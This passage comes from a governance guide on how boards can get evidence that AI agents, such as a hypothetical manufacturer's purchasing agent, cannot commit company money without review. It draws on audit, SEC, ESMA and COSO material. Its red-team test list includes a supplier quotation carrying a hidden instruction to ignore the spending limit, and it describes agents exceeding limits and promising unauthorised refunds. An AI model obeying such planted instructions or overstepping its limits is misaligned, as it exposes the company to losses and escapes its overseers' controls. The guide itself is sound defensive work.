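| Total | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The buyer checks quantities well but prices poorly, perhaps because the approval screen does not show the last price paid. This difference is the most useful finding, and the overall rate of 20% would hide it. Adding the last price to the screen would probably help more than telling her to concentrate.

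The miss rate also replaces the guess that 1% of orders are faulty. Suppose the buyer refused 24 genuinely faulty orders during the year. If she catches 80% of faults, there were about 30 in total (24 ÷ 0.8), so about 6 got through. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to spot, and as varied, as the real ones. If the finance employee writes obvious errors, the result will flatter everyone. (The next section covers how much confidence 60 tests can support.)

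Planting many more fake orders would give a more precise figure but a less realistic one, because a buyer who sees a fake every hour will look harder than usual. Managers should also not discipline a buyer for a single miss. A buyer could get a perfect score by refusing every order, so the company also has to count the good orders she refuses.

### Warning signs that management should report

The approval rate is the first figure most people ask for, but it is hard to interpret. If 1% of orders are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of orders and one who misses half the faults approves 99.5%. In a month of 250 reviews, the two would differ by about one refusal. A high approval rate is therefore a reason to test reviewers with planted faulty orders.

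Time per decision is mainly useful for identifying approvals that were too quick. Nobody can compare an order with the production plan in five seconds. But a long time is little evidence of careful review, since the buyer may have opened the order and left it open while doing something else.

Management at the hypothetical manufacturer could report these figures to the audit committee every quarter, separately for each reviewer:

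| Figure | When to investigate | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on planted errors, by type of fault | Above 10% for any type | The planted errors were unusually difficult |
| Share of requests approved | 100% over a quarter (about 750 reviews) | The agent made no errors, which the planted tests can help to check |
| Share of approvals in less than 30 seconds | Above 5% | The buyer had already discussed the order with the plant |
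| Approvals without opening the source records | Any | She checked the stock in person |
| Approvals in quick succession | Ten or more within five minutes | Several orders belonged to one project |
| Refusals that a manager overruled | More than two | The buyer misunderstood a new product |

The thresholds are starting points for one manufacturer, and a company with different orders should set its own. It should not tell reviewers the exact time limits, because a buyer who knows that approving within 30 seconds triggers a question can wait until the thirty-first second to click.

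## What evidence the board can ask for

The figures on reviewers cover only the orders that reach a buyer. A board also needs evidence about commitments that no person sees, and it should decide what that evidence has to prove before asking for it. The "can" in "No AI system can commit our money without human review" may refer to permission, ability or legal effect.

### Permission, ability and legal effect

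The board should ask the company secretary to sign a statement about **permission**: "The company has given no AI system authority to commit it without review." The secretary can prove this from the delegation of authority, the board minutes and any letters in which officers passed on their powers. At the hypothetical manufacturer the statement would be false, because the board lets the purchasing agent place orders up to $5,000 without review, but the secretary could sign a version that names this exception. The statement is weak evidence of what will happen, since the agent placed the $40,000 order even though the delegation of authority never allowed it.

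A board should insist on a statement about what AI systems are able to do, such as "No AI system is able to pay or sign without a person's release", because someone can test it by trying to make a system do so. The statement has to name the routes for committing money that it covers, since an agent that clicks "accept" or writes "yes, please go ahead" has agreed to something without signing in the usual sense. The manufacturer could make the statement about bank payments and the electronic signature service. For purchase orders, it could state only how much its AI systems are able to commit without review.

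Nobody can guarantee that an AI system will never create a legal obligation for the company, because that depends on what a customer or supplier reasonably believed and on how a court treats the system's words. Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot described a discount that the airline's policy did not allow, even though the chatbot itself made no payment.

The board should not accept a statement about legal effect from management, and the company should not sign one for anyone else. A lender or a large customer might well ask for one in a questionnaire. If the company signed one for a lender and a court later enforced a chatbot's promise to a customer, the company could owe the customer the money and also be in breach of its warranty to the lender. The company can instead offer the statement about ability, together with its cap on unreviewed orders.

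### Reasonable assurance in US law

Management cannot be certain about ability either, so the board has to decide how much assurance is enough. Companies with securities registered in the US already have a legal standard. Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires them to maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance of four things:

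- transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization";
- the company records transactions well enough to prepare its accounts and keep track of its assets;
- nobody has access to assets except under a general or specific authorization;
- someone compares the recorded assets with the real ones at reasonable intervals and acts on any difference.

A standing approval is a general authorization, and an approval given after prior review is a specific one. The Act therefore doesn't require a person to look at every order. A $4,000 order within the purchasing agent's limits has management's general authorization. The $40,000 order had neither type of authorization, but one such order would not prove that the company broke the law, because the controls only have to give reasonable assurance.

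Section 13(b)(7) defines reasonable assurance as the degree that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs", but gives no percentage. The degree required presumably depends on the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it. A prudent official might accept a daily check on stock orders with a $250,000 cap. She would probably not accept an exposure of $9m an hour if the only safeguard were a sentence in a prompt and an engineer could set a limit in the ordering software in an afternoon.

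The Act also forbids anyone to knowingly circumvent the controls or knowingly fail to implement them. The manager who forgot to restore the purchasing agent's limit probably didn't violate this rule, but a manager who left the limit at $50,000 so that buyers wouldn't have to review orders might have violated it.

The section's scope is disputed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds in 2023, partly on the theory that the software company's poor cybersecurity violated it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *SolarWinds Amicus* (2024) argued that the text covers only accounting controls, not all internal controls, and the trial judge dismissed that part of the case in July 2024. A purchase order fits the section better than a weak password because it is a transaction that ends up in the accounts. It is less clear whether the section covers a refund that a chatbot promises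 without the finance department's knowledge. A private company can still adopt the standard voluntarily.

### Six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

| Evidence | What the board can learn from it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Management's word | Which officer will answer for the claim | Anything management doesn't know |
| A list of AI systems, reconciled to bank and credential records | Which systems have the means to commit the company | Agents that work through an employee's own login |
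| Tests of design | Whether the control would be good enough if it worked as intended | Whether it does work |
| Attempted breaches | Whether the control stopped particular attempts | Attempts that nobody thought of |
| Internal audit | Whether people outside purchasing and IT get the same results | Anything left out of the audit plan |
| An outside report | Whether an independent firm reaches the same conclusion | Anything outside the agreed scope |

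The ranking assumes that the auditors do real testing. An internal auditor who only reads the list of AI systems has weaker evidence than an engineer who tries to get past the spending limit and fails. The board should ask what the testers did as well as who they were.

*Ensuring Financial Integrity in an Agentic AI Workflow* (Magee, 2026) claims that most management teams cannot reconstruct an AI agent's audit trail. A director can check this at her own company by choosing one order an agent placed last month and asking management who authorized the agent to place it, what information the agent used and whether anyone reviewed it. If management needs a week to answer, she has little reason to rely on its assurances about the other orders.

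#### Lists and tests of design

An incomplete list can make every later check look better than it should. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the trading firm tried to write down its controls. A draft from September 2011 left out a trading group that produced a large share of its orders. Another desk, which had recently made erroneous trades, was missing until July 2012. Knight's reviewers had to spend much of their time correcting the document before they could evaluate the controls in it.

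The search described earlier starts from the credentials and finds who or what uses each one. Reconciling the list also means starting from each AI system on it and checking that the system has only the credentials its entry allows.

A test of design checks whether a control could work at all. Knight had put a $2m limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up in August 2012. But it had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so orders kept going out after the account had exceeded it. The main risk screen showed the firm's positions but not the limits, so staff had to memorize them. A reviewer could have found both faults by asking an engineer to explain what would happen when the account reached $2m.

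#### Attempted breaches

In an attempted breach, someone deliberately tries to make the system do what it shouldn't. The tester needs written permission and a block at the last step, as in the planted-error tests, so that no supplier receives a real order. At the manufacturer, she might try these:

- an order for $25,001, and one for 24,000 in a currency worth more than the dollar, to see whether the software converts it;
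- a $4,000 order that the agent changes to $60,000 after the software has accepted it;
- a quotation with a hidden instruction to ignore the limit;
- an order to a supplier that nobody has approved;
- an acceptance by email;
- another order, at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, after someone has pressed the stop button.

KPMG expects companies that rely on an AI system's outputs to have documented testing that would withstand scrutiny from regulators and external auditors. For riskier systems, it suggests ongoing testing and perhaps independent assurance. KPMG sells assurance services, but the advice is sensible for a system that spends $75m a year.

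#### What SOC 1 and ISAE 3000 reports cover

A **SOC 1 report** is an independent accountant's report on the service provider controls that are relevant to customers' financial reporting. The provider might run payroll or host ordering software. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

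A clean type 2 report on the company that hosts the manufacturer's ordering software may be good evidence that the host controls who can alter the program, but it doesn't show that the manufacturer entered the right limit or that its purchasing agent has no email account. SOC 1 reports usually list controls that customers must operate themselves, and the finance chief should check that her staff operate them. The report may also exclude the host's own suppliers, including any that provide an AI model.

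**ISAE 3000** is an international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information. It leaves the subject open, so the manufacturer could hire a firm to report on the exact statement its board wants, such as that no AI system was able to release a bank payment by itself. The firm would need clear criteria for judging that statement. It could give reasonable assurance, with a positive opinion, or limited assurance, which takes less work and amounts to saying that it found no sign of a problem. A director has to check the report for its scope and level of assurance, because the standard's name doesn't indicate either.

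Neither kind of report can guarantee how a court will rule or that a system will behave the same way next month. The ordinary audit doesn't provide that assurance either. The U.S. Code's *Management assessment of internal controls* requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and in many companies the auditor must also attest to the assessment. But these checks concern whether the accounts are accurate, and they still are when the company correctly records an unwanted order.

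### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose internal audit makes 300 attempts to get an order past the manufacturer's limits, and all of them fail. This result supports a much weaker claim than "the agent cannot exceed its limits."

If the control fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it stops all 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

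(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A control that failed 1% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 300 tests. At 50,000 orders a year, that rate would mean 500 failures. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of the failure rate that would have this one-in-twenty chance of passing them all.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Failures in 50,000 orders |
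|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 2,400 |
| 300 | 1% | About 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 5 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | About 1 |

The 500 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. It also assumes that the control has to stop every order, as it would if the agent malfunctioned and kept ordering too much. If only 100 orders in a normal year would break a limit, a 1% failure rate would let one through.

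In other respects, the calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats each attempt as an independent random draw from the situations that the control will face. Software with a fixed rule will normally treat identical orders identically, so 300 copies of the same $30,000 order are really one test. For such a control, a dozen attempts chosen just above and below the limit are better evidence than hundreds of similar ones. Fraudsters don't choose at random either, and will keep looking for a case that the tester left out.

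#### Why a missing credential is better evidence

Sampling alone can never support the claim that no AI system can pay. Proof that no AI system holds the necessary credential is much stronger evidence, because someone can check every credential. If the manufacturer's bank has nine logins that can release payments, the finance chief can check all nine in a morning. She needs to confirm that each belongs to a named employee and that each release requires a code from a device the employee carries.

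Some doubt remains, because the bank's list of users would not have shown that the treasury manager had given her login to an AI tool. The separate device makes lending a login less dangerous, as long as nobody forwards the codes to a mailbox the tool can read.

This kind of proof isn't available for purchase orders, because the purchasing agent needs a credential to do its job. The best evidence for them comes from reading the rule in the ordering software, testing it around the limits, and comparing all of last year's orders with their approvals, together. A computer can compare 50,000 orders in minutes, so there is no need to sample them. The comparison would find any recorded order that broke the rules, but it can't find a weakness that nothing has exploited yet.

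#### How much 60 planted errors can support

The miss rate of the buyer who missed 12 of 60 planted errors is also uncertain. It was measured at 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 32%. She refused 24 genuinely faulty orders. At a 20% miss rate, 6 others would have got through, but across the interval the number would be somewhere between 3 and 11.

The results for each type of fault are less certain still. She missed only one of 20 excessive quantities, but her true miss rate for them could be as high as 25%. She missed nine of 20 price faults, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The manufacturer should therefore add the last price to her screen without waiting for more data.

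### Why a model update or a new tool voids old tests

A failure rate applies only to the tested system. If the provider replaces the purchasing agent's model, internal audit's 300 results are for a system the company no longer uses. The new model may be better on average and still misread a stock record that the old one read correctly. *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (Lamb, 2026) lists frequent system changes among the risks that the guidance identifies.

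Some tests remain valid when the company changes models. The $25,000 block in the ordering software works the same way whichever model sends the order, so tests of the block don't need repeating until someone changes that software or gives the agent a way around it.

A new tool can give an AI system a way around human review. Suppose the IT department gives the purchasing agent an email account so that it can chase late deliveries. The agent can now also accept a supplier's offer by email. The company has not tested this, because all 300 attempts in its tests went through the ordering software.

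| Change at the manufacturer | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | How the agent handles quantities, prices and hidden instructions |
| The purchasing director rewrites the agent's instructions | The same, and whether the agent still buys what the plant needs |
| The agent gets a new tool | Every limit, by every route that the tool opens |
| The agent starts to buy a new category of parts | The limits, approved suppliers and accepted terms for that category |
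| The IT department upgrades the ordering software | Every block and cap, and the stop button |

This table adapts a list in the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. ESMA treats a change as material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include retraining a machine learning component and replacing an outside provider.

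ESMA also warns that small changes can add up to a material one. If the purchasing director edits the agent's instructions every week, no single edit may seem worth a new test. He should compare each version with the one that internal audit last tested, since a comparison with last week's version would show only the latest edits.

Knight's case shows how long a fault from an untested change can go unnoticed. According to the SEC, Knight stopped using its old trading code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the function that told this code to stop once a customer's order was complete, and it did not retest the code afterward. Seven years later, that code sent the unwanted orders.

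Some providers update their models without any action by the customer. The manufacturer's contract should lock the model version or require notice of a change. The specimen clause requires prior review of every order after a change, and the purchasing director should lift that requirement only when he has new test results.

### What US law requires of automated trading

Stockbrokers faced the problem of fast, unreviewed commitments well before AI agents existed. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers and dealers with direct access to the markets. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a firm to do the following:

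- set credit or capital limits in advance, and reject orders that would exceed them in total;
- reject orders of the wrong price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
- keep these financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control";
- review at least once a year whether the controls work, following a written procedure, and keep a record;
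- have its chief executive certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

The SEC's rule relies on limits that software applies before an order leaves the firm, and it does not require a person to look at each order. The manufacturer's caps work the same way. Like the supplier cap, the provision on short periods and duplicates addresses the risk that a series of acceptable orders can add up to an unacceptable total.

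A firm can have exclusive control over software it didn't write. The National Law Review reports that SEC staff allow brokers to use independent third-party risk tools. Likewise, the manufacturer can buy its ordering software, but the agent's supplier should not be able to raise the cap.

The rule does not apply to a company that buys bearings. A mistaken purchase order harms the buyer and perhaps the supplier, while Knight's orders moved the prices of dozens of stocks and affected other investors. This difference is a reason for the SEC to regulate brokers more strictly, but a board might still want similar protection for its own company's money.

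#### Knight Capital's certificate

The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay a $12m penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was small next to the $460m trading loss, but the findings are useful to anyone who must sign a statement about controls.

In March 2012, less than five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. He should have certified that the controls themselves complied, but he hadn't noticed the difference. Before signing, he had received a report with certifications from eight senior employees, which contained a similar error. The SEC treated the certificate as a violation in itself.

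A statement that a company has processes gives a board little assurance, because nearly every company has them. A board should send back "We have a framework for overseeing AI" for the same reason. Better wording would not have saved Knight, because its controls were inadequate and a correctly worded certificate would have been false.

A signature is useful mainly because a careful officer will want to see test results before signing. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. In its first assessment, Knight largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned.

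Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5m. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. A report to the board should therefore state, for each incident, whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

### How the European rules compare

The EU's rules on trading algorithms focus more on how a firm produces its evidence than on one person's signature. An investment firm must test its algorithms before using them and after every material change, and it must assess and validate its systems each year. Its risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies the report identifies. It must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the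 previous six months.

ESMA's briefing is not binding. It draws on a 2024 review of firms' controls, which followed the market crash that Citigroup's mistaken order set off in May 2022. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, ESMA now expects firms to have hard blocks that reject orders automatically as well as soft blocks that only alert the trader. The trading, risk and compliance functions should all help set the hard-block limits. Both the trader and an independent risk function should monitor the algorithm in real time.

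The EU's technical rules on algorithmic trading don't explicitly mention AI, but ESMA encourages supervisors to check that firms consider it in their annual self-assessment. ESMA also wants compliance staff to understand how AI affects an algorithm's decisions.

ESMA's point that a person's approval does not exempt a system from the rules also applies well outside trading. If software chose the price or quantity, the trading still counts as algorithmic, even when a trader has to authorize each order. A manufacturer could apply the same principle by testing its AI purchasing agent on the orders that buyers review, since the buyers depend partly on the agent getting them right.

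ESMA also holds a firm fully responsible for algorithms it obtains from others. The contract should let the firm suspend the algorithm without the provider's consent and access test documents and records. A company that rents a purchasing agent should ask for both rights.

The American certificate is the better model of accountability for a board, because one named officer has to answer for the result, but the European rules are better on evidence. An officer who bases the certificate on a validation report checked by internal audit is much less likely to repeat the mistake of Knight's chief executive.

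### A specimen report to the board

The finance chief of the hypothetical manufacturer could give the board a one-page report like this every quarter. All the figures are invented. She should list exceptions even when nothing has gone wrong, because the board needs to know how an AI system could still commit money without human review.

> **AI systems and the company's commitments, quarter to 31 December 2026**
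>
> **Statement.** I have reasonable assurance that during this quarter no AI system listed below could release a bank payment, or sign a contract through our signature service, without a person's approval. I also have reasonable assurance that together they could place no more than $250,000 of purchase orders in any 24 hours without human review. I give no assurance about whether a court would hold the company to something an AI system wrote or accepted.
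>
> **Scope.** This report covers the purchasing agent, customer-service agent, office assistant, advertising agent, contracts agent, forecasting tool and payment-matching tool. On 4 January we compared this list with the bank's logins, company cards, signature accounts, access keys and supplier ledger. The report does not cover the packaging business we bought in November.
>
> **Exceptions.** The purchasing agent sent about 10,700 orders, worth $9.3m, under its standing approval. The advertising agent can spend up to $2,000 a month on its own card. The customer-service agent can still promise refunds in conversation. Its filter stopped 188 of 200 test promises, so a fault could cost us about $58,000 a month. We cannot stop employees from accepting online terms on their private devices.
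>
> **Tests.** Between 15 and 18 December, internal audit made 300 varied attempts to send orders outside the purchasing agent's limits. None succeeded, which supports a failure rate below about 1% for attempts of this kind. The bank confirmed that every login able to release payments belongs to a named employee and needs a code from a separate device. On Saturday 21 November, staff took 11 minutes to stop the purchasing agent and cancel its access. Buyers missed 3 of 15 planted errors.
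>
> **Incidents.** On 9 November an AI assistant in an employee's browser, which was not on our list, ordered $1,900 of tools through her login. We kept the tools. The ordering software now requires every employee to confirm purchases by phone. On 17 November the purchasing agent raised nine $3,000 orders for the same seals. The software should have released only the first, but it released three before the supplier cap held the rest. The supplier took back the surplus for a $400 fee. We have corrected the rule for all parts, and the December tests included this fault.
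>
> **Changes since the last report.** The provider replaced the purchasing agent's model on 14 December. Buyers reviewed every order until 21 December, when the purchasing director accepted the new test results. No AI system received a new tool or a higher limit.
>
> **Signed:** the finance chief, 8 January 2027. I have read the test records, and the head of internal audit has confirmed her team's results to me in writing.

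## How this fits existing risk and control frameworks

Most large companies already list their risks, test their controls and have auditors check the results. The finance chief's report on AI systems will cost less to produce if it draws on that work. But the frameworks behind the work cover different things, and a manager asked about one can easily offer a certificate under another.

### What each framework is for

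**Enterprise risk management** is how a company decides how much risk to take in pursuit of its goals. The hypothetical manufacturer's board uses it to decide that it will accept up to $2m of unreviewed commitments before someone stops a faulty system. Many companies follow a 2017 framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which is funded by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. FM magazine's *Updated COSO ERM framework ties in risk with strategy* describes how the framework builds on a 2004 version. ISO 31000, an international standard last revised in 2018, serves the same purpose but is more general. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and describes a cycle of identifying, analyzing, evaluating and treating risks. Companies can't be certified against it because it contains guidelines rather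 than requirements.

**Internal control** keeps the company's activity within the limits the board has set. COSO's 2013 framework divides it into five components: the control environment (who is responsible, and what conduct the company expects), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. The $250,000 daily cap is a control activity. According to Protiviti's *COSO's guiding principles for board oversight* (2026), companies in the US capital markets usually choose the COSO framework when they report on their financial controls.

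**The Three Lines Model**, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in its current form in 2020, divides risk and control roles into three lines. The first line runs the business and manages its risks, the second gives expert support and challenges the first, and the third is internal audit, which is independent of management. The manufacturer's purchasing director and buyers are in the first line, and the finance employee who checks the unreviewed orders is in the second. The AI agent is in none of them, because each line consists of accountable people. If the IT department sets up another AI system to check the agent, that system is also a tool and does not add a line.

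**AI standards** cover the system itself. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST in 2023, is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, published the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an outside body can certify compliance. A certificate is reasonable evidence of orderly management, but it doesn't show how much the purchasing agent can spend, because the standard sets no monetary limits.

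### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO released *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., 2026) on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance applies COSO's 2013 framework to AI "instead of creating a separate governance framework". A company that already uses the 2013 framework therefore has nothing new to adopt, and nobody can fail to comply with the guidance.

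The guidance groups AI systems by what they do rather than by product name, because product names change too quickly. The table lists the guidance's eight capability types, with examples from the hypothetical manufacturer.

| Capability type | At the hypothetical manufacturer | How it could lead to a bad commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reads prices from suppliers' quotations | A misread price reaches every later step |
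| Data transformation and integration | Combines the stock records of two storerooms | It drops one storeroom, and the agent orders too much |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matches invoices to purchase orders | It clears a false invoice, and an employee releases the payment |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Finds a shortage, chooses a supplier and sends the order | Directly |
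| Judgment, forecasting, and insight generation | Forecasts how many bearings the plant will need | The agent orders on the strength of a bad forecast |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Looks for duplicate orders | It misses one, and the time for returning the goods runs out |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarizes a supplier's new terms | The summary omits an indemnity, and a buyer accepts the terms |
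| Human–AI collaboration | Drafts an employee's reply to a supplier | The employee sends "yes, please go ahead" without reading it |

Only one of the eight commits money by itself, but a single purchasing agent may use five or six of them to place one order. Classifying the agent only as "autonomous task execution" would leave out the stock record that caused the $24,000 mistake.

Emett and his co-authors then go through the five components. Much of what they recommend is good practice for any software, but some of it applies directly to spending.

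- For the control environment, they want every AI tool to have a named owner with the authority to change it, and a board that can demand independent validation.
- Under risk assessment, a company should first ask whether it needs generative AI at all. The manufacturer might not. A fixed rule that orders 200 bearings whenever stock falls below 100 would cover many of its small orders, and an engineer could test it completely.
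- For control activities, they treat whatever an AI system produces as a claim that needs evidence. The amount of human checking should depend on the risk, including how fast harm could spread.
- Under information and communication, the company should keep the prompts, inputs, outputs and model versions that someone would need to reconstruct a decision.
- Monitoring should combine continuous measurement with separate evaluations, because accuracy can decline too slowly for a dashboard to show it.

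#### Authority, approval and segregation of duties

The guidance asks companies to define "posting authority by role", which means deciding who or what may enter a transaction in the accounts. In its example, an agent that reconciles accounts may post an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match is above a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. All other entries go to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, a record of the change, and a check of sample entries afterwards.

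This design is sound for bookkeeping, but a company should not copy it unchanged for purchasing. An accountant can reverse a wrong entry before the books close, but the manufacturer cannot reverse an order that a supplier has accepted. The agent's confidence is also a poor substitute for a spending limit, because the agent that counted only one storeroom had no data that cast doubt on the plant's need for 2,000 bearings.

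For segregation of duties, Emett and his co-authors advise separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve or review its output. They also warn that an AI system that assigns reviews can itself undo this separation. In their example, a wrong tag sends an audit file to a junior employee. At the manufacturer, the same kind of error could send the request for a $6,000 pump back to the engineer who submitted it.

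#### How far it covers agents that act

The guidance covers AI agents, since its definition of generative AI includes models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with outside tools. One of the eight types is largely about agents, and the discussion of fraud warns that they bring "authorization risks, excessive agency, and insecure interfaces". But the worked examples are about extracting, matching, forecasting, routing and drafting. None shows an agent placing an order, signing a contract or releasing a payment. The closest is a passing mention of software that processes insurance claims.

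The guidance is useful for deciding who owns an agent, who may change it and what records to keep. It offers little help with how much an agent may commit, to whom and on what terms, and it does not discuss when the company is legally bound. Singapore's framework is more useful for deciding where a person must approve an agent's action.

### COSO's advice to boards and risk managers

COSO published two other relevant documents in 2026. One, written with the accounting firm PwC and released on 31 March, sets out 12 principles for board oversight (COSO, 2026). Three apply here: the board should make clear who has authority for what, see that the company manages technology within its risk appetite, and oversee internal control. The principles are general enough that few boards would disagree with any of them. Nicodemus reports in *COSO withdraws draft corporate governance framework due to shifting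 regulations* that COSO had withdrawn a fuller draft the year before, after extensive feedback and a change in federal law. Protiviti points out that the final version is neither a mandate nor a basis for attestation, so a statement that a board "follows COSO's principles" is very weak evidence.

The second document, *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), is more practical. It begins with a director who receives a coloured chart, a list of 25 risks and a paragraph on risk appetite, and still cannot tell what management wants from her. It suggests that a statement of risk appetite should say what the company will accept, how it will know that it is near the boundary, and what it will do if it crosses that boundary. A statement that doesn't end in a clear "then we will" is too abstract to use. *COSO Releases Board Governance and ERM Guidance* (Lamb, 2026) reports that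 only 7% of respondents to COSO's survey described their risk management as fully integrated into strategic decisions.

Luttenton and colleagues also criticize the usual way of ranking risks, which multiplies likelihood by impact. Suppose the manufacturer's management thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a runaway agent costs the company $9m. Multiplying gives $90,000, the same score as for billing mistakes that cost $90,000 every year. The billing mistakes would be a minor concern, but the runaway agent would take nearly a quarter of a year's pre-tax profit. Reporting a range of outcomes would show this difference, which a single score hides.

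### One risk from statement to remaining exposure

A risk register lists a company's risks, with an owner and a response for each. The hypothetical manufacturer might complete the entry for its purchasing agent as follows. The figures are invented, and the entry gives amounts instead of a score.

| Field | Entry at 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk statement | A fault, a wrong record or a dishonest supplier causes the purchasing agent (login PA-01) to order goods that we do not need, or to pay too much, and we owe the money before anyone notices. |
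| Category | Purchasing, with the tag "AI system" |
| Exposure before controls | $9m an hour |
| Appetite | The board accepts up to $2m of unreviewed commitments before someone stops the agent. Its cap of $250,000 in any 24 hours keeps us well below that. |
| Owner | The purchasing director |
| Preventive controls | A buyer reviews every order above $5,000 and any unusual quantity. The ordering software enforces the approved suppliers, the $10,000 cap per supplier and the daily cap. |
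| Detective controls and stop | Finance checks the unreviewed orders within 24 hours. Any buyer can stop the agent. |
| Indicators and actions | If unreviewed orders pass $220,000 in 24 hours, finance examines them within the hour. If the daily check is late, buyers review every order until finance has caught up. If buyers miss more than 10% of planted errors of any type, the purchasing director changes the approval screen. |
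| Latest readings | The highest 24-hour total was $212,000. No check was late. Buyers missed 3 of 15 planted errors, so the purchasing director is changing the screen. |
| Assurance provider | Internal audit attempts to breach the limits every year and after each material change. All 300 attempts in December failed. |
| Remaining risk after controls | A sudden fault could commit us to $500,000. Buyers may approve about $68,000 of faulty orders a year. Overpaying by 1% would cost $750,000 a year, and none of the controls above would catch it. |
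| Decision | The finance chief accepts the first two amounts. For the third, finance will compare the agent's prices with outside quotations every quarter from February 2027. |
| Next review | 31 March 2027, or before any change to the agent's model, instructions or tools |

The $68,000 is the yearly total for the six faulty orders that a buyer with a 20% miss rate would let through, at $11,300 each. The $500,000 depends on finance finding a fault within two days, so a late check triggers a separate action.

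The largest residual exposure comes from the most mundane fault. The $500,000 is also only a commitment, whereas the $750,000 would be lost. A risk register that recorded only ratings would probably have listed this risk as "medium", and nobody would have thought to compare prices.

Luttenton and colleagues advise treating the first thresholds as working hypotheses. The $220,000 trigger may prove too low for the busy weeks before a plant shutdown, in which case the purchasing director can propose a higher one. The board should not let him treat its own $2m limit as a working hypothesis.

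### Whether AI needs its own risk category

Some companies list "AI" as a risk beside fraud and cyber security, while others put each AI risk under the process where the loss would occur. The entry above does the second, which is closer to COSO's approach. Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) also argues that a company should control the whole workflow rather than the AI tool. Uniqus Consultech sells advice on such controls, but the argument is sound. An unwanted order costs the same whether a person or a program placed it, and the purchasing director can change the supplier list directly, while a "head of AI risk" would have to ask the director to do it. Separate categories also lead to disputes about where a loss belongs when an employee has approved an AI system's bad proposal.

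The argument for a separate category is that several processes can fail from the same cause. Suppose the purchasing agent, the customer-service agent and the 40 office assistants all run on one provider's model, and a bad update affects them on the same day. Before the manufacturer filtered its customer-service messages and blocked sign-up pages, the separate exposures were $500,000 of orders, $960,000 of refunds and $240,000 of subscriptions. Each is less than half of the board's $2m threshold, but together they come to $1.7m, a total that three owners looking at three separate entries would not have seen.

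The possible failure of a shared model justifies one extra risk entry, but not a separate category. The manufacturer should keep each loss under purchasing, contracts, payments or fraud, and tag the entries that involve an AI system. The finance chief can own the extra entry, since she already signs the report on all the systems. A company whose main product is an AI system may well want a full category.

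### When section 404 applies

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the yearly assessment of controls over financial reporting and the auditor's attestation mentioned in the last section. Management assesses the controls as they stand at the end of the financial year.

The US regulator defines these controls to include reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorized. This does not necessarily bring every AI spending limit within section 404, because in practice management judges a weakness by its possible effect on the accounts. A weakness is material if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent, or detect in time, a material error.

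The $24,000 bearing order was a bad commitment that the manufacturer recorded correctly. Emett and his co-authors give an example of the opposite, in which every purchase may have been authorized but the accounts were wrong. An AI system estimated expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system failed to record what the company owed in the months between invoices, and the accountants had to make a correction later.

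An AI commitment is most likely to matter under section 404 when the finance department doesn't know about it. If the customer-service agent promised everyone a $300 refund and finance checked only once a quarter, as much as $2.88m of refunds could be missing from the year-end accounts, more than the manufacturer's $2m materiality threshold. Very large unwanted orders can also become an accounting problem, because the company may have to value surplus bearings below what it paid.

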